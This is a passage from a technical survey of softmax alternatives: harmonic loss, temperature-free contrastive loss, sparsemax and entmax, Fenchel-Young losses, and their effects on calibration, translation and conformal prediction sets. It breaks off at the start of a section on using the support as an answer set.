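Some researchers have tried to design output layers that need no temperature. An ordinary output layer computes each logit as the dot product of the last hidden vector and a weight vector for the class, so longer vectors can give larger logits and more confidence. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, replace the dot product with the straight-line distance d between the two vectors. The closest class gets the highest probability:

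pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) / (1/d₁ⁿ + 1/d₂ⁿ + … + 1/d_Kⁿ)

The developer chooses the exponent n in advance, and the loss is still minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. For distances of (1, 2, 4) and n = 2, the terms are 1, 1/4 and 1/16, and the probabilities are about 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. Doubling every distance divides every term by 4, so the probabilities stay the same.

Harmonic loss still has a temperature. Since 1/dⁿ equals exp(−n log d), the formula is softmax applied to the scores −log d at a temperature of 1/n. With the same distances, n = 1 gives a top probability of 0.57 and n = 4 gives 0.94. Baek and colleagues suggest setting n near the square root of the number of dimensions, because distances between random points become nearly equal in high-dimensional spaces, and a larger exponent keeps the differences meaningful. For GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, they use n = 28.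 With that exponent, a token 10% farther away than the closest one gets about one fourteenth of the closest token's probability.

Harmonic loss changes the point at which training can stop. Softmax loss reaches zero only if the logit gaps become infinite, whereas harmonic loss reaches zero when the hidden vector lands exactly on the right class vector, so the weights don't need to keep growing to reduce the loss. The class vectors then act as centres of their classes, which makes them easier to interpret.

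Harmonic loss still gives the network an incentive to be overconfident. It assigns a probability of exactly 1 to a class at a distance of zero, which softmax never does, and one-hot training labels reward the network for reaching that distance. With n = 28, a class at a distance of 0.1 is 10²⁸ times as probable as one at a distance of 1. A network that memorizes its training images could therefore become just as overconfident as one trained with softmax, even if its weights don't grow.

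Using distances has an advantage far from the training data, because the class probabilities can become nearly equal. Suppose two class vectors lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and n = 2. A hidden value of −0.5 is 0.5 from the first and 2.5 from the second, which gives the first class a probability of 0.96. At −10 the distances are 10 and 12, and the probability falls to 0.59. At −100 it is 0.51. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence also falls with distance in radial basis function networks, whereas it keeps rising in ReLU networks. But an unfamiliar image can still produce a hidden vector close to a class vector, and the network would then be confident anyway. Baek and colleagues did not test harmonic loss on unfamiliar inputs.

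The experiments with harmonic loss mostly test whether networks learn readable representations and generalize quickly. (SoLU is also meant to make networks more readable, but it changes the hidden layers.) One task was to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. A natural representation for this is a circle, like a clock face with 31 hours. Small fully connected networks trained with harmonic loss placed the numbers on a flat circle in almost every run, while those trained with cross-entropy often did not. Transformers formed circles about equally often with either loss, though those trained with harmonic loss had less unexplained variation. Harmonic loss also reduced grokking, in which a network learns its training examples long before it can answer new ones.

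Another task was to predict the fourth corner of a parallelogram on a 5 × 5 grid from the other three. Networks trained with harmonic loss almost always recovered the grid exactly, and two dimensions captured all the variation in their representations. With cross-entropy, the grids were imperfect or left variation in other dimensions.

The evidence from less artificial data is more limited. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, single-layer networks reached 92.5% accuracy with either loss. The harmonic network's weights looked like the digits and were almost zero near the edges of the image, where pixels carry little information.

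Baek and colleagues also trained two versions of GPT-2 Small. The harmonic version had a slightly lower validation loss (3.146 compared with 3.159), but its learning rate was ten times higher, so the loss function may not explain the difference. To assess interpretability, they checked whether word pairs such as jump–jumped and fasten–fastened form parallelograms, as they should if the same step always leads from present to past. The harmonic model did better on all twelve kinds of word pair. The test used only the two directions in which the word representations vary most.

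The paper reports no calibration measure. Validation loss is a proper scoring rule, so it is sensitive to calibration, but it also depends on how well the model separates likely tokens from unlikely ones. Two models with nearly equal losses can therefore be calibrated quite differently.

### Other distance measures

*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) tested harmonic loss with a range of non-Euclidean distances on five image datasets and three types of language model. Cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, worked best overall. On images, it often matched or exceeded the accuracy of cross-entropy, although cross-entropy remained a strong baseline on TinyImageNet, the hardest dataset. Cosine distance also gave good results for BERT and GPT, but no distance offered a satisfactory balance for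 the Qwen-style model.

In the tests, very sharp temperature settings for cosine distance made language-model training less stable and predictions worse, so the developer still has to tune the temperature.

Miller-Golub and colleagues measured interpretability by how much of the variation in the hidden vectors lies along a few directions. On images, Bray–Curtis distance (total difference relative to total size) and Chebyshev distance (the largest difference in any one coordinate) scored best. This measure is only indirect evidence of interpretability, since those few directions can mean nothing to a person. For language models, Miller-Golub and colleagues also count a high effective rank as a sign of good performance. Effective rank rises as variation spreads over more directions, so this goal tends to conflict with the interpretability measure.

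It is also unclear which formula the experiments used. The main text defines probabilities with 1/dⁿ, but the appendix describes code that applies softmax to negative distances. With that version, scale matters. Doubling distances of 1, 2 and 4 would raise the top probability from 0.71 to 0.88. If the code works as described, the proof that uniform rescaling leaves the probabilities unchanged does not apply to the models in the experiments. The study's listed measures cover accuracy, prediction loss, training stability, the structure of representations and carbon emissions, but not calibration.

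### Contrastive learning without a temperature setting

Temperature is especially troublesome in contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognize two altered versions of the same image as a pair. The network compares images by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1. The training loss divides the similarities by a temperature and applies softmax, and it falls as the probability of the true pair rises.

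*Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (Kim and Kim, 2025) shows why the temperature is hard to choose. Suppose there is one true pair with similarity C and one false pair with similarity −C. At a temperature of 1, the true pair gets a probability of only 0.88 even when C = 1, so the loss still has a sizable gradient after the network has reached the best possible answer. A temperature of 0.1 fixes this, but the gradient is already down to about 0.001 at C = 0.5, so learning nearly stops halfway. A temperature of 0.25 avoids both problems with two pairs, but not with sixteen.

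Their solution replaces each similarity c with log((1 + c)/(1 − c)), which is twice the inverse hyperbolic tangent of c. This maps similarities between −1 and 1 onto all real numbers: 0 stays at 0, 0.5 becomes 1.10, 0.9 becomes 2.94, and the result grows without limit as c approaches 1. Softmax then gives each pair a weight proportional to (1 + c)/(1 − c). Similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0 get weights of 19, 3 and 1, which normalize to probabilities of about 0.83, 0.13 and 0.04. In the two-pair example, the gradient reaches zero only at C = 1.

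The method still has a sharpness setting, but its value is fixed. Squaring the weights would give an equally valid formula with sharper probabilities, so Kim and Kim have in effect chosen an exponent of 1. Their experiments suggest that this is a good default. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 84.65%, compared with 84.43% for the best of four temperatures and 80.69% for the worst. On anomaly detection, average AUROC was 97.28%, compared with 97.22% for the best temperature. Differences were also small on graph classification, gender bias in text and film recommendation, so the main benefit is avoiding the search for a temperature.

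None of these results concerns calibration. This matters less in contrastive learning, where the softmax probabilities are used only to train the representation, not as forecasts. In a classifier, the inverse hyperbolic tangent could harm calibration, because it removes the limit that logit normalization places on confidence by keeping the logits within a fixed range.

### Computing the temperature in advance

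A less radical option is to keep the temperature but calculate it before training. Hasegawa and Sakai (2025), in *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification*, start from the fact that a logit is a sum of M products, where M is the number of entries in the last hidden vector. If the products are independent and similar in size, the standard deviation of the sum grows with √M. The same reasoning leads transformers to divide attention scores by the square root of the key length. Their basic formula is

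T = 0.7239 √M − 4.706

with a minimum of 1. For a ResNet-50, where M is 2,048, it gives a temperature of about 28. The formula also requires batch normalization just before the output layer, which standardizes each entry of the hidden vector across a batch of examples. A corrected formula adjusts the temperature for the number of classes and for how much the classes overlap.

The method spares developers a search because Hasegawa and Sakai did one for them. They fitted the constants to the results of many training runs on small image datasets. They then tested the formulas on eight other datasets, with these average accuracies:

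| Network and training | T = 1 | Basic formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 63.61% | 71.74% | 72.15% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 85.54% | 83.58% | 86.85% |
| Swin Transformer, fine-tuned | 85.00% | 80.96% | 87.31% |

The basic formula helped when training started from scratch but did worse than a temperature of 1 in both fine-tuning tests. The corrected formula had the higher average in all three tests, but a standard vision transformer that used it reached only 5% accuracy on one of the eight datasets. Changing the learning rate raised that to 54%. The networks at T = 1 did not have the extra batch normalization, so the table does not isolate the effect of temperature.

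Xuan and colleagues also found that higher training temperatures can improve accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 reached 74.6% at a temperature of 1 and 78.2% at 10. Neither study reports calibration, which can't be reliably inferred from accuracy here. A network trained at a high temperature can compensate by learning larger logits, so its predictions may still be highly confident.

The temperature used in deployment then becomes critical. Xuan and colleagues trained networks at temperatures of up to 100 but tested them all at 1. This doesn't affect accuracy, but it does affect confidence. A logit gap of 100 gives a confidence of 0.88 at a temperature of 50 and near-certainty at 1.

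The paper also tested the networks against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. Under an attack called PGD, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0% for the network trained at a temperature of 1 and 93% for the one trained at 50. Part of this difference may arise because PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which almost vanishes when softmax is nearly certain. Under a different attack, called C&W, the second network's accuracy was only 36%.

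## How do sparsemax and entmax produce exact zeros?

Lowering the temperature shrinks the smaller softmax weights but never makes them exactly zero. Sparsemax and entmax instead subtract a threshold from the scores and set any negative results to zero. All three functions solve the same kind of optimization problem.

### One definition for three functions

Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, describe these functions as a trade-off between following the scores and staying uncertain. For a vector of scores z, each function returns the probability vector p that maximizes

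p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p_K z_K − Ω(p)

The score-weighted sum is highest when all the probability goes to the option with the highest score. The regularizer Ω is a penalty that is lowest for an even split and highest for complete certainty. Without it, the top option would always get a probability of 1. The three functions differ only in this penalty:

| Function | Regularizer | Formula for Ω(p) |
|---|---|---|
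| Softmax | Shannon negentropy | Σ pᵢ log pᵢ |
| Sparsemax | half the squared length of p | ½ Σ pᵢ² |
| Entmax | Tsallis negentropy | (Σ pᵢ^α − 1) / (α(α − 1)) |

Negentropy is entropy with its sign reversed, so subtracting it rewards uncertainty. In *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019) derived entmax by looking for a penalty between those of softmax and sparsemax. The Tsallis entropies give a penalty for every α above 1. At α = 2 it equals the sparsemax penalty minus a constant, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the softmax penalty.

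For sparsemax, maximizing the expression is the same as finding the probability vector closest to z. With three options, the possible outputs form a triangle. Softmax's output is always strictly inside the triangle, but the point closest to z is often on an edge, where one probability is zero, or at a corner, where two are.

### Why small probabilities disappear

For the scores (1, 0.6, −0.5), sparsemax returns (0.7, 0.3, 0). Moving 0.01 of probability from the first option to the third would lower the score-weighted sum by 0.015 but lower the sparsemax penalty by only about 0.007, so the third option stays at zero. The same move would lower the softmax penalty by about 0.05, which is more than the 0.015 loss.

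With softmax, the gain per unit of probability moved to a zero-probability option grows without limit as the amount moved shrinks, so every option gets at least a little probability, however low its score. *Learning Classifiers with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) traces the difference between softmax and sparsemax or entmax to the slope of the entropy where a probability is zero. That slope is infinite for Shannon entropy and finite for Tsallis entropies with α above 1.

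### Computing sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo give a simple algorithm:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find the support, which is the set of options that will get a probability above zero. For each k, add up the top k scores, subtract 1 and divide by k. The support contains the top k options for the largest k whose k-th score exceeds this number.
3. Use the number for that k as the threshold τ.
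4. Subtract τ from every score and replace negative results with zero.

With the scores (1, 0.6, −0.5), the candidate threshold for k = 2 is (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3. The second score, 0.6, is higher, so the second option belongs to the support. For k = 3 the candidate is (1.1 − 1)/3, or about 0.03, and the third score is lower, so the third option is excluded. The threshold is therefore 0.3. Subtracting it from the scores gives 0.7, 0.3 and −0.8, and sparsemax sets the negative value to 0.

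The third score could fall to −5 without changing the output, so the probabilities don't show how far below the threshold an option's score was. Softmax discards less information, since its probabilities determine every difference between the scores.

### Entmax between the two

Entmax also uses a threshold, but it rescales the scores first and applies a power afterwards:

pᵢ = [(α − 1)zᵢ − τ]₊^(1/(α − 1))

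The brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero, and τ is the one number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At α = 2, the formula is sparsemax. At α = 1.5, it halves the scores, subtracts τ, replaces negative results with zero, and squares the rest.

The halved scores in the example are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.25, and τ is about −0.299. Subtracting τ from each gives 0.799, 0.599 and 0.049, and the middle row below shows their squares.

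| Function | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.639 | 0.359 | 0.002 |
| Sparsemax | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The third option gets a probability just above zero under 1.5-entmax. If its score fell from −0.5 to −0.6, the output would be exactly (0.64, 0.36, 0).

Squaring also makes probabilities approach zero gradually, while sparsemax probabilities fall linearly and stop abruptly at zero. This affects training when the function is used inside a network, as in attention. Peters and colleagues point out that the derivative of sparsemax depends only on which options have nonzero probability. It is the same at (0.99, 0.01, 0) as at (0.5, 0.5, 0), whereas the derivative of 1.5-entmax differs between them and so may be more useful for training.

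"Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models" compares the functions in translation models, using the same α for attention and output. 1.5-entmax scored best in all six translation directions. For Romanian to English, it scored 30.15 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations), compared with 29.12 for softmax and 29.20 for sparsemax. When the two α values were varied separately for German to English, the output α affected the score much more than the attention α, and the best output value was about 1.33.

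The German-to-English vocabulary had 17,993 words and word pieces. At each step, 1.5-entmax gave exactly zero probability to all but 16 of them on average, and sparsemax to all but about 8. In a separate model that inflects words, only three possible outputs for the past participle of "draw" had nonzero probability, including "drawn" and "drawed".

### Training when the right answer has probability zero

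Cross-entropy is infinite when the right answer has probability zero, so a single such example makes the average loss over the training set infinite. Martins and Astudillo considered adding a small constant to every probability, but the resulting loss is not convex, which makes it harder to minimize.

Fenchel-Young losses avoid the logarithm of the prediction. They use the quantity that the normalization function already maximizes, and measure how far the right answer falls short of the prediction:

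L = [p·z − Ω(p)] − [y·z − Ω(y)]

Here p is the predicted probability vector, y is the target, and p·z is the score-weighted sum. The loss is zero only when the prediction equals the target, and it can't be negative because p has the highest possible value by definition. With the softmax penalty, the formula reduces to ordinary cross-entropy.

In the sparsemax example, the prediction (0.7, 0.3, 0) has a value of 0.88 − 0.29 = 0.59. If the third option is right, the target (0, 0, 1) has a value of −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. The loss is the difference between these values, 1.59, which is large but finite. If the first option is right, the loss is 0.09.

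The gradient with respect to the scores is the prediction minus the target, p − y, as it is for softmax with cross-entropy. If the third option is correct, the gradient is (0.7, 0.3, −1), so training lowers the first two scores and raises the third. Subtracting this gradient once from the scores would give (0.3, 0.3, 0.5), and the third option would then have the highest probability, about 0.47. The network can therefore recover from giving the correct option zero probability.

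The same gradient shows that the loss does not itself push probabilities to zero when the answer is uncertain. If a network cannot tell a group of images apart, and 67%, 24% and 9% of them belong to the three classes, the average gradient is zero only when the predicted probabilities match those frequencies. Cross-entropy has the same ideal prediction, and with either loss, a network that memorizes its training labels can miss it.

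Sparse losses have a clearer advantage when the target contains zeros. Martins and Astudillo generated artificial documents that each mixed a few topics and trained models to estimate each topic's proportion. The softmax and sparsemax losses did about equally well on short documents. Above roughly 400 words, where the topics were easier to identify, the sparsemax loss was consistently better because models trained with it could identify which topics were absent.

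### The separation margin

Sparsemax and entmax losses reach zero once the right answer's score exceeds every other score by a finite amount, called the separation margin, whereas cross-entropy stays above zero at any finite gap. The margin is 1 for sparsemax and 1/(α − 1) for entmax. It is 2 at α = 1.5 and 10 at α = 1.1, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1.

The table gives the loss for two classes when the right answer leads by various amounts.

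| Score gap | Cross-entropy (softmax) | 1.5-entmax loss | Sparsemax loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.391 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.062 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |

Blondel and colleagues prove that when an entropy is a sum of separate terms, one per option, its loss has a margin if and only if its normalization function can reach every point of the simplex. That includes the edges and corners, where some probabilities are exactly zero. The margin equals the slope of one term at probability 0 minus its slope at probability 1. For sparsemax the slopes are ½ and −½, so the margin is 1. For softmax the slope at 0 is infinite, so no finite gap between scores brings the loss to zero.

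A margin in the loss removes the incentive to increase the scores indefinitely, but it doesn't limit confidence, because the loss reaches zero only when the correct class has a probability of exactly 1. As the score gap grows, confidence rises toward 1 faster under a sparse function than under softmax. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73 under softmax, 0.83 under 1.5-entmax and 1 under sparsemax.

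### Temperature and the size of the support

Multiplying the penalty by a positive number has the same effect as dividing the scores by that number, so temperature works in all three functions. In sparsemax and entmax, it also changes how many options have any probability. For the scores (1, 0.6, −0.5), the support varies with temperature as follows:

| Function | One option | Two options | Three options |
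|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | never | never | any temperature |
| 1.5-entmax | up to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.93 | above 0.93 |
| Sparsemax | up to 0.4 | 0.4 to 2.6 | above 2.6 |

Sparsemax gives the highest-scoring option a probability of exactly 1 when the temperature is at or below the gap between the top two scores, which is 0.4 here. Softmax only approaches 1 as the temperature falls toward zero.

Martins and Astudillo used this effect to predict several labels for one item, such as the topics of a news article. After training, they multiplied the scores by a constant, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature, and predicted every label that still had a nonzero probability. They chose the constant using held-out data. Across five datasets, the results were close to those of softmax with a tuned cut-off.

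### Other ways to control the zeros

Sparsegen, by Laha and colleagues, is one of several related functions that give developers more direct control over sparsity. It subtracts an extra term, weighted by a coefficient λ below 1, from the distance that sparsemax minimizes. The simplest version is equivalent to applying sparsemax to z/(1 − λ), so choosing λ amounts to setting the temperature to 1 − λ. Values of λ near 1 leave only the top option, and very negative values approach an even split.

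Their second function, sparsehourglass, addresses the complaint that softmax and sparsemax treat (0, 1) and (100, 101) alike. Before applying sparsemax, it multiplies the scores by

(1 + Kq) / (|z₁ + … + z_K| + Kq)

where K is the number of options and q is a positive setting. With q = 1, the factor is 1 for (0, 1), which gives the output (0, 1). For (100, 101) it is about 0.015, and the output is close to (0.49, 0.51). Larger values of q bring the function closer to ordinary sparsemax. Smaller values make it depend more on the proportions between scores, but also let its output change more sharply.

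*r-softmax* (Bałazy, Struski and colleagues, 2023) modifies softmax so that the developer can set the rate of zeros directly. On several multi-label datasets, r-softmax did better than other sparse functions and about as well as softmax. A fixed rate is easy to understand, but it loses an advantage of entmax, whose number of zeros adapts to how clear the scores are.

A broader family replaces the entropy with an f-divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences*, Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025) use f-divergences to construct convex losses that include cross-entropy as a special case and allow a non-uniform reference distribution. Their results, like those of the translation experiments, favour an intermediate setting, with α = 1.5 performing well across several tasks.

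### The cost of finding the threshold

Entmax has to find the threshold τ, which takes more computation than the single sum softmax needs. For α = 1.5 and α = 2, sorting the scores gives τ exactly, but a full sort is slow for a language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Peters and colleagues therefore sort only the largest scores, since few options get nonzero probability.

For other values of α, bisection finds the threshold. The threshold lies within a known interval, so the algorithm computes the probabilities at the midpoint and checks whether they sum to more or less than 1. It then keeps the half that contains the threshold and repeats. In the 1.5-entmax example, the interval runs from −0.5 to about −0.08, and ten repetitions narrow it to a width of 0.0004.

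On one graphics processor (GPU), their German-to-English model processed about 14,500 words per second during training with softmax, 13,000 with partially sorted 1.5-entmax and 10,500 with bisection. The slowdown can be larger with a full sort. In *Speeding Up Entmax*, Tezekbayev, Nikoulina and colleagues (2021) found that softmax was almost twice as fast as fully sorted 1.5-entmax when translating from English to Russian.

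"Speeding Up Entmax" proposes α-ReLU, which uses the entmax formula but keeps the threshold τ fixed during training and use. It ran as fast as softmax and translated as well as 1.5-entmax or better. Its outputs need not sum to 1. On two test sets, the average sums were about 1.24 and 1.09, so an output of 0.6 is not a probability of 60%. This matters little for choosing the next word but makes the raw outputs unsuitable as confidence estimates.

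Recent work has focused on attention, where a long text may need a separate threshold for each of many thousands of tokens. *AdaSplash* (2025) combines bisection with Halley's method, which uses the function's slope and curvature to take larger steps towards the threshold. The combination was much faster than standard bisection and used 512 MB of memory instead of 896 MB.

Its successor, *AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), usually needs only one or two steps. It first rescales and shifts the scores so that the highest is 1, which means only scores above 0 can receive weight. It sorts these scores into a histogram, with eight bins by default, and computes an approximate threshold from the counts. Because the method rounds each score down to the edge of its bin, the estimate is never above the true threshold and is less than one bin width below it. A more precise search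 then starts from this estimate.

The program also skips blocks of tokens in which every attention weight is zero. When more than about 60% of blocks are empty, a training step is at least as fast as with FlashAttention-2, a highly optimized program for softmax attention. With fewer empty blocks, FlashAttention-2 is faster. These gains don't automatically carry over to an output layer, because it has no later averaging step in which zeros save work.

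### Consistency and convergence

Besides the speed of each step, the choice of loss affects how many steps training takes and what it converges to. Pu and colleagues analysed both effects in early 2026. They prove that sparsemax and entmax losses, like cross-entropy, are top-k calibrated, meaning that minimizing the loss on unlimited data leads to the best possible list of k answers. Despite its name, this property concerns which answers a model selects, not whether its confidence is accurate. They also prove a similar result for DCG, a ranking measure that gives more credit to relevant items near the top.

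Softmax always gives a higher-scoring option a higher probability. Sparsemax and entmax never reverse the order of the scores, but they give every option below the threshold a probability of zero, so those options tie.

Those ties also affect training, because a wrong answer with zero probability has a gradient of zero, so small changes to its score don't change the loss. In the translation model with 16 words in the support, a typical training step would not adjust the scores of nearly 18,000 wrong words. This saves effort on obviously wrong words, but a wrong answer just below the threshold may be the one that the network needs to learn to distinguish from the right answer. The right answer doesn't have this problem, because its gradient is −1 when its probability is zero.

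Pu and colleagues also derive slower convergence rates for the sparse losses. The sparsemax loss can curve twice as sharply as the softmax loss, so training may require smaller steps. Their derivation treats the output layer separately, with a penalty on large weights, so the rates may not hold for deep networks as a whole.

*Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (2025) suggests that margins can also speed up training. It estimates how many steps gradient descent needs to reach a target loss ε when a flat boundary can separate the classes. For one loss without a margin, the estimate includes an extra term proportional to 1/ε⁴, which the paper attributes to the missing margin.

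Pu and colleagues tested the sparse losses on three recommendation datasets. The losses were competitive in a simple matrix model but did substantially worse in two more complex networks. They needed lower learning rates, and they reached their best results in fewer passes through the data, but each pass took longer. Rankmax, a related sparse function that sets its threshold according to the right answer's score, did better, which supports the idea that the other sparse functions discard informative wrong answers. In translation, by contrast, 1.5-entmax beat softmax. Recommendation differs because a user may like many items that the data don't record, so it is unclear how far either result applies to other tasks.

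## Are sparse output probabilities better uncertainty estimates?

In theory, softmax and entmax should be equally well calibrated. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) shows that the entmax loss, like cross-entropy, is equivalent to a proper scoring rule whenever the true answer has a probability above zero. For sparsemax, the rule is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the target, a version of the Brier score. If the prediction is (0.7, 0.3, 0) and the first option is right, the loss is half of 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.09.

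Since both losses have the same ideal forecast, any difference in calibration must come from how networks learn in practice. Sparse outputs could be better or worse calibrated, because the separation margin stops the logits from growing, but only after confidence has reached 1.

### Six translation directions

The most direct comparison is Peters and Martins (2021), *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, which trained small transformers to translate between English and three other languages, using 200,000 to 610,000 training examples per language pair. Some models used softmax with cross-entropy loss, and others used 1.5-entmax with its own loss. To measure calibration, Peters and Martins gave each model the correct translation up to a certain point and recorded its most probable next token. They then grouped these predictions into ten bins by confidence and compared confidence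 with accuracy in each bin. The table shows the resulting expected calibration error (ECE), with and without label smoothing of 0.1.

| Direction | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Softmax, smoothed | 1.5-entmax, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.146 | 0.123 | 0.078 | 0.049 |
| English to German | 0.149 | 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.039 |
| Japanese to English | 0.186 | 0.147 | 0.116 | 0.099 |
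| English to Japanese | 0.167 | 0.147 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| Romanian to English | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| English to Romanian | 0.188 | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.123 |

Without smoothing, entmax had a lower ECE than softmax in all six translation directions, by 0.02 to 0.04. Smoothing lowered the ECE of softmax by more, 0.06 to 0.07, so smoothed softmax was better calibrated than unsmoothed entmax in every direction. When both models used smoothing, entmax was clearly better calibrated only for German and for Japanese to English.

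Part of the advantage may come from better translation. Unsmoothed entmax beat even smoothed softmax on BLEU in five of the six directions, and an overconfident model's ECE falls if it gets more answers right at the same confidence. Peters and Martins did not try temperature scaling, which might have closed the gap by adjusting a single number. They also do not report how much ECE varies between training runs, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

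### Label smoothing for sparse outputs

Ordinary label smoothing does not work with entmax. It is equivalent to adding a penalty for how far the model's probabilities diverge from an even split, and this penalty is infinite if any probability is zero. Peters and Martins solved the problem by keeping the entmax loss and changing only its target, which becomes a mixture of the one-hot label and an even split. This works for any Fenchel-Young loss. They prove that, apart from a constant, it adds one term to the original loss:

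ε × (score of the right answer − average score)

Here ε is the share of probability that smoothing spreads evenly. The added term increases the loss slightly each time the right answer's score rises, so complete certainty no longer gives the lowest loss.

With three options and label smoothing of ε = 0.1, softmax matches the smoothed target when the right answer's score is 3.3 above the others, and 1.5-entmax matches it when the lead is 1.57. 1.5-entmax gives the other options zero probability only when the lead reaches 2, so an entmax model that matched its smoothed targets would produce no zeros.

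In practice, most of the zeros remained even with smoothing. Without it, the translation models gave a nonzero probability to about 0.1% of the vocabulary on average. Smoothing of 0.1 raised this to between 0.8% and 8.7%. The highest figure, for German to English, is about 1,500 of nearly 18,000 tokens. The zeros probably remained because the target probabilities for wrong tokens are too small for the network to match precisely. Each is about 0.000006, and entmax gives a token zero if its score is just 0.005 too low.

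### When the best translation is no translation

Peters and Martins also tested how often a model gives the empty string, a translation with no words, a higher probability than the translation it produces. The models generate translations with beam search, which here extends five promising candidates token by token and drops the rest. Beam search usually misses the empty string, but a model that ranks an empty translation above a good one still has the wrong probabilities.

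The problem arises because every extra token lowers the probability of a translation. If each token in a good 25-token translation has a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of only about 0.004. The empty string needs only the end-of-sentence token, so if softmax gives that token a probability of 0.005 at the first position, the empty string is more probable than the good translation. Entmax can give the token a probability of exactly zero there, and then no search will return an empty translation.

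Unsmoothed softmax models ranked the empty string above the beam-search translation for 4% to 23% of sentences, depending on the translation direction. Unsmoothed entmax models did so for less than 1% of sentences in every direction.

Smoothing made softmax much worse on this test, raising the range to 22–54%. One reason is that it moves some probability to every token, including the end marker. It also lowers the probability of the good tokens, and the effect compounds over a sentence. If the probability of each token in a 25-token translation falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the whole translation becomes 28 times less probable.

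With smoothed entmax, the rate stayed below 1% in both German directions but reached 44% for English to Romanian. In the other three directions, it differed greatly between training runs. The number of nonzero tokens does not explain these differences, because smoothing added far more of them in the German models than in the Romanian ones. The empty string can have nonzero probability only if the end marker is one of those tokens.

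For English to Romanian, smoothing lowered the ECE of softmax from 0.188 to 0.125 but raised the empty-string rate from 4% to 47%. ECE can improve while the empty-string rate worsens because ECE is calculated from only the most probable token. It doesn't measure whether the rest of the probability goes to good synonyms or to thousands of nonsensical continuations. That distinction matters when a system samples its answers or multiplies probabilities over a long text, but not when it uses only the top answer.

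### What a zero rules out

The zeros that remove bad answers can also remove the right one. If a translation model gives the correct token a probability of zero at any step, the whole correct translation has a probability of zero, however probable its other tokens are. A zero also prevents later evidence from changing the conclusion. Suppose a classifier gives a rare tumour a probability of 0.02, and a blood test then gives a result that is 50 times as likely with that tumour as without it. Bayes' rule raises the probability to about 0.5. If the classifier had given the tumour a probability of zero, the probability would stay at zero whatever the test showed.

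Exact zeros also make evaluation harder. Perplexity, the usual measure for language models, uses the same logarithm as cross-entropy, so it becomes infinite for an entire sample if the model assigns zero probability to a single correct word. *Sparse Text Generation* (Martins, Marinho and Martins, 2020) proposes three alternatives. One adds a small constant to every probability before computing perplexity, so it evaluates a modified version of the model. Another uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which never exceeds log 2 for any word.

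The third is the sparsemax score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and equals one minus half the squared distance between prediction and target. For the prediction (0.7, 0.3, 0), the score is 0.91 if the first option is correct and 0.21 if the third is. These scores make comparisons possible, but they treat a probability of zero almost the same as one in a million. The logarithmic loss is about 14 if the correct answer was given a probability of one in a million and infinite if it was given zero. If ruling out the correct answer would be catastrophic, an infinite penalty may be appropriate.

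A probability of zero is harder to interpret when new data differ from the training data. It means only that an answer's score is too far below the others, and the network learned how to score answers from the training data. For example, a network trained in one hospital may have learned that a certain texture rules out a certain tumour, although in another hospital the scanner produces that texture. A softmax network could make the same mistake and give the tumour a probability of 0.001, which is also far too low, but the tumour would remain among the possible diagnoses.

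Far from the training data, the logit gaps of a ReLU network keep growing, so entmax would assign a probability of exactly 1 to one class, whereas softmax only approaches 1. Peters and Martins measured calibration only on the development sets that accompany their training data, so their results do not show how entmax behaves under distribution shift.

If the system keeps the logits, raising the temperature can restore answers that were given zero probability. The developer then has to decide how high to set the temperature so that the correct answer gets a nonzero probability often enough.

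### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a way to make that decision. It returns a set of answers instead of a single one and guarantees that the set contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This rate is called the coverage. Suppose a hospital has a trained classifier and 99 labelled scans that were not part of its training data. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which is higher for answers that fit the input less well. A common choice is one minus the answer's softmax probability.
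2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the 99 scans.
3. Sort these scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new scan, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 scans (99 labelled and one new) is equally probable. The score of the new scan's true answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The classifier doesn't need to be accurate or calibrated. If its probabilities are poor, the sets get larger but still contain the true answer 90% of the time.

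The 90% is an average over all inputs. A method's prediction sets could contain the truth for 95% of easy scans and 60% of hard ones and still meet the target if hard scans were rare enough.

### Using the support as the answer set

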